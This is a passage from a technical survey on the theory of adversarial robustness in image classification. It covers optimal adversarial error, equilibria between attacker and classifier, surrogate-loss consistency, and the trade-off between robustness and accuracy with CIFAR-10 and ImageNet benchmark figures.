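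In the opening example, 2ε is 0.2. Only −1 inputs between 0.8 and 1 have any +1 input within that distance, and they make up a fifth of their class. Pairing each such $x$ with $x+0.2$ matches them exactly with the +1 inputs between 1 and 1.2. The other 80% of each class must be paired with inputs more than 0.2 away, so $D_\varepsilon=0.8$ and the lowest adversarial error is $\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.1$. The threshold at 1 has this error, so it is optimal. The ordinary Bayes error is 0, so all of the 0.1 is due to the attacker.

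*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* extends the formula to classes of unequal size. If −1 is $T$ times as common as +1, with $T\ge1$, the floor is

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\le Tp_-}D_\varepsilon(q,p_+)\Big]$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution that never exceeds $Tp_-$. This lets us match the rarer class with whichever part of the commoner class lies closest to it.

Suppose −1 is three times as common as +1 in the example. We can again match a fifth of the +1 inputs, so $D_\varepsilon$ is still 0.8 and the lowest possible adversarial risk is $0.2/4=0.05$. The best threshold is now 1.1, which leaves +1 inputs below 1.2 vulnerable but protects every −1 input.

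On a finite sample, the same calculation tends to underestimate the lowest adversarial risk. On average, the sample minimum is never higher than the true one, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. For example, if no two training images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, the sample minimum is zero, but new images may still fall between them. Kim and Kwon prove a central limit theorem for the sample minimum around its own average, but they need to smooth the problem to get one around the true value. Their proofs rely on a regular transport cost, so they don't automatically cover the all-or-nothing cost of an epsilon ball.

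### An equilibrium over all classifiers

The order of play matters in some games, as the section on training showed, but *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* proves that it makes no difference when the defender may use any classifier and the attacker chooses a pair of distributions. Write $e(A,p'_-,p'_+)$ for the error of the region $A$ on the attacked distributions. Then

$$\max_{p'_-,\,p'_+}\ \min_A\ e(A,p'_-,p'_+)\;=\;\min_A\ \max_{p'_-,\,p'_+}\ e(A,p'_-,p'_+)$$

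where each new distribution is within $W_\infty$ distance ε of the original. For two labels, the 0-1 loss and inputs that are lists of $d$ numbers, both sides attain their values. The best attack and the best classifier then form a Nash equilibrium.

In the example with equally common classes, the attacker shifts the −1 inputs between 0.8 and 1 up by 0.1, and the +1 inputs between 1 and 1.2 down by 0.1. Both groups end up spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, where they are indistinguishable. Any classifier therefore gets half of them wrong, which is a tenth of all inputs. The threshold at 1 has an error of 0.1 under this attack, and no other attack can raise it, so the threshold and the attack are in equilibrium.

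The mixed classifier, with +1 from 0.9 to 1 and −1 from 1 to 1.1, also misclassifies only a tenth of inputs under this attack. But it isn't part of an equilibrium, because the attacker could fool it on a fifth of inputs by switching to a different attack. So a classifier can be a best response to the best attack without being robust.

The one-parameter game in the section on training had no equilibrium when the attacker had to make a single fixed shift. It has one if the attacker can split the probability at an input between two destinations, as a coupling allows. If the attacker moves half to −1 and half to +1, the expected loss is $\theta^2+1$. The defender's best choice is then θ = 0, which gives the attacker no reason to change.

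The theorem also holds in more general spaces if any two inputs have a point exactly halfway between them. The attacker needs this midpoint to move both inputs to the same place. Suppose instead that any two different inputs are at distance 1 and the budget ε is 0.5. Every pair is then within 2ε, but the attacker cannot move any input. In the more general spaces where the theorem holds, the proof shows that the order of play doesn't matter and that the players have choices from which neither can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching. It does not show that an exactly optimal classifier exists. An earlier proof that no equilibrium exists applies to a different attacker, whose moves are penalized rather than strictly limited.

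### A penalty on the decision boundary

The adversarial error is the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can move to make it wrong. These inputs all lie within ε of the decision boundary, so we can treat their share as a penalty for placing the boundary where inputs are dense.

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, work with this penalty. Let $u(x)$ be a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a definite +1 and 0 a definite −1, and take the loss to be the distance between the score and the right answer. The adversarial risk is then the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$, where the *adversarial total variation* is

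$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(\max_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u-u(x)\Big)\,d\rho_-(x)+\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(u(x)-\min_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u\Big)\,d\rho_+(x)$$

and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball around $x$. The first integral adds up how far the attacker can raise the score on −1 inputs, and the second how far it can lower the score on +1 inputs. For continuous densities and l2 balls, as ε shrinks, $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ approaches the length of the boundary (its area, in three dimensions), weighted by the density of the data along it.

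For the threshold at 1 in the opening example, the ordinary error is 0 and $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ is 1, so the penalty is 0.1. A score that rises linearly from 0 at 0.9 to 1 at 1.1 has an ordinary risk of 0.025 and a penalty of 0.075, so both have a total of 0.1. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 makes the minimisation convex, and one can recover an adversarial Bayes classifier from its solution.

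*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) splits the risk in a similar way. It measures how far the adversarial error exceeds the ordinary Bayes error, so the benchmark includes the part of the floor that remains even when the distribution is known. Up to constant factors, this excess equals the excess ordinary error plus the probability that the classifier gives both answers within the ball around an input. For the threshold at 1, the excess ordinary error is 0 and the probability is 0.1.

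The penalty also favors simple boundaries. When many classifiers share the lowest ordinary error, those that minimize adversarial risk approach one with the shortest weighted boundary as ε shrinks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with data that do not determine the best label within a strip. Ordinary training produced a boundary that zigzagged through the strip to fit the training points, while adversarial training and a total-variation penalty both produced short boundaries with long straight stretches.

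Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that in any bounded region, the adversarial Bayes classifier's boundary lies within a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the ordinary Bayes classifier's boundary. If the ordinary boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. They assume that the difference between the two class densities grows at a definite rate with distance from the ordinary boundary, which rules out wide regions where the densities are nearly equal.

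An earlier bound used $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is almost 1 for an image with thousands of values, whatever the budget $\varepsilon$. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension $d$, although the constants do. The version for finite data is less practical, because it needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples.

### The 2026 duality result

The maxima and minima inside $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ make it hard to differentiate. As with Danskin's theorem, an ordinary gradient exists only when the worst points are unique. Bungert and Schmitt replace each maximum with an average. The largest score in a ball equals the largest average score that any probability distribution on the ball can produce, since that distribution can put all its weight on the highest point. A choice of one such distribution for every input is a *random walk*, a rule for jumping at random from each $x$ to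 somewhere in its ball. If $m^-$ and $m^+$ are the walks for the two classes, then for continuous scores

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\max_{m^-,\,m^+}\ \frac1\varepsilon\bigg[\iint\big(u(x')-u(x)\big)\,dm^-_x(x')\,d\rho_-(x)+\iint\big(u(x)-u(x')\big)\,dm^+_x(x')\,d\rho_+(x)\bigg]$$

For the evenly rising score, one optimal pair of walks always moves −1 inputs up by 0.1 and +1 inputs down by 0.1.

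For fixed walks, the expression is linear in the score, so we can regroup it to multiply the score at each place by the difference between the probability arriving there and the probability leaving. Bungert and Schmitt call this net flow, with suitable signs, a nonlocal divergence, by analogy with the divergence of a fluid.

The total variation is thus the maximum of many linear functions. The functions that attain the maximum give its *subgradients*, which generalize gradients to points where the total variation has a kink. The result identifies all the subgradients for continuous scores. For scores that may jump, the maximum is usually approached but not attained, and the subgradients are limits that are harder to describe.

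A similar formula for the classical total variation led to fast algorithms for removing noise from images. These algorithms alternate between improving the image and improving the flow, and Bungert and Schmitt suggest that the same approach could work here. They describe their result as a first step. It treats the score as a function that can be chosen freely, but a training method adjusts a network's parameters, and the risk is generally not convex in those parameters.

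### When a surrogate loss leads to the best classifier

No convex surrogate loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution, as the coin-toss example showed earlier, but a convex loss can still be consistent for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows that, when the data have a density, driving the adversarial logistic risk to its minimum is guaranteed to drive the adversarial error to its minimum if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The same holds for the other common convex losses.

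The opening example has many inequivalent best thresholds, so the logistic loss fails there, even though the labels of unaltered inputs contain no randomness. For example, suppose the mixed classifier has a score of −10 below 0.9, 0.01 from 0.9 to 1, −0.01 from 1 to 1.1, and 10 above that. Its adversarial logistic risk is 0.1397. The lowest possible value is $0.2\log 2=0.1386$, because under the best attack a fifth of the inputs are equally likely to have either label. Moving the two small scores toward zero and the two large ones away from it brings the risk as close to the minimum as we like, but the adversarial error stays at 0.2, twice its minimum.

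Training would not necessarily produce such a classifier. A score that rises steadily through the same range also approaches the lowest logistic risk, and its adversarial error is 0.1. The theorem shows only that a nearly minimal surrogate risk is possible with either one.

If −1 is three times as common as +1, this problem disappears. Where the attacked classes overlap, −1 is three times as likely as +1, so the logistic loss is lowest at a score of about −1.1, and scores near zero are no longer close to optimal. In general, for data with a density, the best classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no region where both labels are equally probable.

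*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* turns this into a rate. Suppose that under an optimal attack for the surrogate, the probability of +1 is always at least α away from one half. For a loss φ that depends on the margin, let $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ be the lowest average loss at an input whose label is +1 with probability η. Then

$$\text{excess adversarial error}\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess adversarial surrogate risk}}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)}$$

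where each excess is the amount above the lowest value any classifier can reach. In the three-to-one example α is 1/4, and for the logistic loss the factor works out at about 20. An excess surrogate risk of 0.001 therefore limits the excess adversarial error to about 0.02. The constant may not be the best possible. If the floor is zero, as when the classes are at least 2ε apart and have densities, the factor falls to $1/\phi(0)$, which for the logistic loss is the $1/\log 2$ of the earlier bound.

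For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance, the best attack shifts each mean towards the other by ε. The labels are still equally probable at the midpoint, so no positive α works. But the midpoint has probability zero, so the best classifier is unique as long as the shifted means don't meet. The paper proves a weaker bound for such cases, which weakens further as ε approaches half the distance between the original means and fails when ε reaches that value.

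Using any of these results requires knowing what the best attack does to the data. Frank's method can be used to find this for many distributions on a line, but a general test for uniqueness in higher dimensions is still an open problem. Nobody can yet check whether the condition holds for photographs.

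## The cost in ordinary accuracy

The classifier with the lowest adversarial error need not be the one with the lowest ordinary error. In Frank's example with two overlapping classes, switching to the threshold that is best at a budget of 0.2 raises the ordinary error from 0.222 to 0.223. Trained networks usually lose much more. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at several l-infinity budgets and attacked each version at its own training budget:

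| Training budget | Unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing unaltered images into each batch didn't avoid the loss. At 8/255, a half-and-half mixture raised ordinary accuracy to 84.72% but cut accuracy under attack to 37.56%. On MNIST with few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, probably because the attacked images served as extra data. That benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy. This led Tsipras and colleagues to ask whether the reduction would remain even with unlimited data.

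### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In their model, the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. The first input value equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ values is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The sign of a single weak value matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of the weak values has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of $2\eta=0.06$ cannot flip the first value, which is 1 or −1, but can move every weak value by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The average then has mean $-0.03y$, and its sign matches the label 0.13% of the time.

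A classifier that uses only the first value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad\text{for } \varepsilon\ge 2\eta$$

With $p=0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19%.

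The proof uses an attacker who subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak value, which gives those values exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label. Let $u$ be the classifier's ordinary error rate on inputs whose first value is right, and $v$ its error rate on inputs whose first value is wrong. Its ordinary error is then $pu+(1-p)v$. After the attack, an input whose first value is right looks exactly like an unaltered input with label $-y$ whose first value is wrong. The classifier labels such inputs $-y$ with probability $1-v$, so it gives the correct answer, $y$, with probability only $v$. By the same argument, it is right with probability $u$ on attacked inputs whose first value is wrong. Since $p\ge\tfrac12$,

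$$pv+(1-p)u\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)v+pu\big]\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered inputs, a classifier has to rely on the weak values when they contradict the first one. They contradict it naturally in about 5% of inputs, and the attacker can make them contradict it in the other 95%.

More data doesn't help, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one designed by someone who knows the distribution. But in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data gives both kinds of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that in their own model, when η is at least $4/\sqrt d$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, a support vector machine trained on the ordinary loss has over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training it on the adversarial loss instead gives the weak values zero weight, and both accuracies equal $p$.

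### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial error into two parts:

$$\text{adversarial error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the ordinary error. The boundary error is the probability that the classifier classifies an input correctly but misclassifies some point in the ball around it.

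In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 1. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0. Adversarial error is the sum of the two, so the constant classifier has half the adversarial error of the perfect one.

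The split holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since both parts can be zero. It is useful in practice because training can weight the two parts differently.

### The TRADES objective

Both parts use the 0-1 loss, so training needs a smooth upper bound on each. Suppose there are two labels, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score, and φ is a decreasing loss with $\phi(0)\ge1$, such as the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms. An error on the unaltered input means that $yf(x)\le0$, so $\phi(yf(x))$ is at least 1. A boundary error means that the score changes sign, or reaches zero, at some $x'$ in the ball. There $f(x)f(x')\le0$, so $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 for any positive λ. Adding the two bounds gives

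$$\text{adversarial error}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

TRADES minimises the right-hand side. For more than two labels, Zhang and colleagues put the weight outside the second loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\beta=1/\lambda$, $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The second term doesn't contain the label, so unlabelled images can help train the network. The search for $x'$ has to start slightly away from $x$, because $D$ and its gradient are both zero at $x$.

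A two-label case shows the effect of the weight β. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered input and 0.6 at the worst point in the ball, while a second gives it 0.6 everywhere. The first network has a cross-entropy of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, and the second has a cross-entropy of 0.511 and a divergence of 0. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.51, so the first network has the lower loss. With β = 6, they are 1.46 and 0.51, so the second does. At β = 0 the objective reduces to ordinary training, and a very large β pushes the network towards giving the same output for every input.

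Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a small CIFAR-10 network with a budget of about 8/255:

| β | Unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rose from 0.1 to 1, accuracy under attack increased by about four points for each point of ordinary accuracy lost. From 1 to 5, the gain was about one point for each point lost. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of β.

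On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% on unaltered images and 56.61% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack later reduced the two robust accuracies to 53.08% and 44.04%. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping explains much of TRADES's lead. With β = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% on unaltered images and 49.14% under PGD, better than Mądry's network on both measures, so Mądry's network had not reached whatever limit the data impose.

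TRADES and adversarial training have closely related goals. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) proves that, for regression with squared loss and equal weights, the TRADES objective minus the unavoidable noise is between half and five times an adversarial risk measured against the true function. The paper also finds a critical size below which perturbations don't change how fast the best achievable risk falls as the data grow. Below that size, an estimator with the standard amount of smoothing is also good enough under attack, up to constant factors. Larger perturbations call for a different amount of smoothing.

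### How far apart the classes lie

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues assumes an attacker who can make inputs with one label look like inputs with the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that attackers cannot do this to standard images at the usual budgets. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest such distance must be greater than 2ε for the ε-balls around differently labelled images not to overlap.

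| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dog and bird. The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

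If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to any change smaller than $r$. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. The distance to a class is the distance to the closest input that could occur with that label. A change smaller than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". This separation result doesn't apply to Tsipras's model, where the classes overlap because the first value is sometimes wrong and Gaussian noise has no limit.

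The weak step in this argument is generalizing from the images in a dataset to all the images that could occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution. A sample from Tsipras's model would easily pass the same test, even though a trade-off provably exists in that model. With 10,000 weak values and 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, whereas 2ε is 0.12. Random points in high dimensions are usually far apart even when their distributions overlap almost completely, so the measured gaps are little evidence that the classes are separate.

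Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack within the 8/255 ball can change what a CIFAR-10 image shows. The altered images may never occur naturally, so they don't necessarily contradict the separation claim, but they make it less certain that a perfect classifier exists at this budget.

Yang and colleagues' training results are stronger evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images and about 93% of them under PGD attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network had therefore learned a boundary that was accurate and robust on the training images but generalised poorly to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the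 amount of training data.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, sometimes improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. With TRADES on SVHN at β = 3, it raised ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on unaltered images, at 96.66%.

### Whether the output should stay constant

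Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, reject a different premise, that a robust model should give the same probabilities throughout the ball. Suppose the true probability of a label is 0.9 at $x$ and 0.6 at a nearby point $x'$. No model can be more accurate than one that outputs exactly these probabilities. But the usual adversarial surrogate risk compares the model's output at $x'$ with the true probability at $x$, which gives a KL divergence of 0.226, so training pushes the model away from the true probabilities.

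Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the output at each point with the truth at the same point:

$$\text{SCORE}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(\cdot\mid x'),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ gives the true probabilities and $p_\theta$ gives the model's. The true probabilities have a SCORE of zero, so by definition the most accurate model is also the most robust.

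Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. If $D$ is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, however, SCORE is close to the usual adversarial risk $R$ computed with the same distance:

$$|R-C|\ \le\ \text{SCORE}\ \le\ R+C$$

where $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. Lowering $R$ at first lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once $R$ falls below $C$, lowering it further raises the lower bound, because the model has become smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to robust overfitting. They observed the effect in a one-dimensional example, where they could calculate $C$.

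Squared error between predicted probabilities replaced KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and plain distances, which trained poorly. In TRADES on a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised ordinary accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. On a WideResNet-70-16 with a million synthetic images and β = 3, ordinary accuracy was 89.01%, compared with 86.94% for the earlier method, at nearly the same robust accuracy. The new loss explains only part of that gain, since lowering β from 6 to 3 in a smaller network that used squared error throughout raised ordinary accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left AutoAttack accuracy at about 61%.

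The redefinition changes the training loss more than the evaluation. Pang and colleagues still report the usual adversarial error, assuming that the most probable label is constant within each ball. That assumption fails in Tsipras's model, where the attacker can change which label is more probable. Under SCORE, the accurate classifier would count as robust there because its labels fit the altered inputs, even though those labels are wrong for the original inputs. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are limited.

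### CIFAR-10 since 2018

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the standard network, which has no defence, has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78%. Mądry's network has 87.14%, and the leading network, from 2024, has 93.68%. The gap from the standard network has thus fallen from 7.6 percentage points to 1.1, while the best known robust accuracy has risen from 44.04% to 73.71%.

Four networks from one 2020 paper help to separate the effects of data and size:

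| Network | Extra photographs | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Without extra photographs, the larger network was no more accurate on unaltered images. Training the same WideResNet-70-16 with extra photographs raised its ordinary accuracy by 5.8 points. With more data, a larger network also helped, but by less than the data did. Better synthetic images raised the same architecture's ordinary accuracy from 88.74% in 2021 to 93.25% in 2023. Most of the improvement in ordinary accuracy since Mądry's network therefore seems to come from more and better data, from which larger networks seem to benefit more.

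The remaining gap of 1.1 points understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the leading network is much larger than the standard one and was trained on far more images. Both advantages might have helped an ordinary network too. Wu and colleagues' robust transformer, at 95.76%, is more accurate than the listed standard network, but making it robust may still have lowered its accuracy.

Another approach combines an ordinary network with a robust one. On RobustBench, a mixture of a ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16 has 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The mixture loses little robustness, but every input has to pass through both networks.

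Training on several budgets at once can also limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 94.19% on unaltered images, 82.62% at 2/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. Giving unaltered images more weight changed these figures to 94.56%, 82.32% and 46.63%. But on a smaller network, the same change improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy at 8/255.

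### The gap on harder datasets

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. One comparison uses the same architecture, or a similar one where no figure for the same one was available. The other uses the best ordinary network on record. The gaps are in percentage points of ordinary accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | Mean gap, matched architecture | Mean gap to the best network | Same, for the ten most robust |
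|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |

The drop in ordinary accuracy is clearly larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though the ImageNet budget is half as large. Only two networks beat their matched baseline, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

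The matched comparison better shows how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks also differ from the robust ones in design and training. Still, about half the matches use a similar architecture instead of the same one, and with exact matches alone the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points. The ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, so newer baselines would probably widen the ImageNet gap. Many of the robust networks also trained on extra images that their baselines did not use.

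CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so its larger gap fits the view that robust training needs more data. The gap also fits the view that finer distinctions rely on weaker features, as in Tsipras's model. Separating the two explanations would require training robust and ordinary networks of the same design on the same increasingly large sets of images.

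*Robust Alignment* (2026) trains with smaller attacks on images near the decision boundary, because full-sized attacks on those images reduce ordinary accuracy and hardly improve robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still described the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle.
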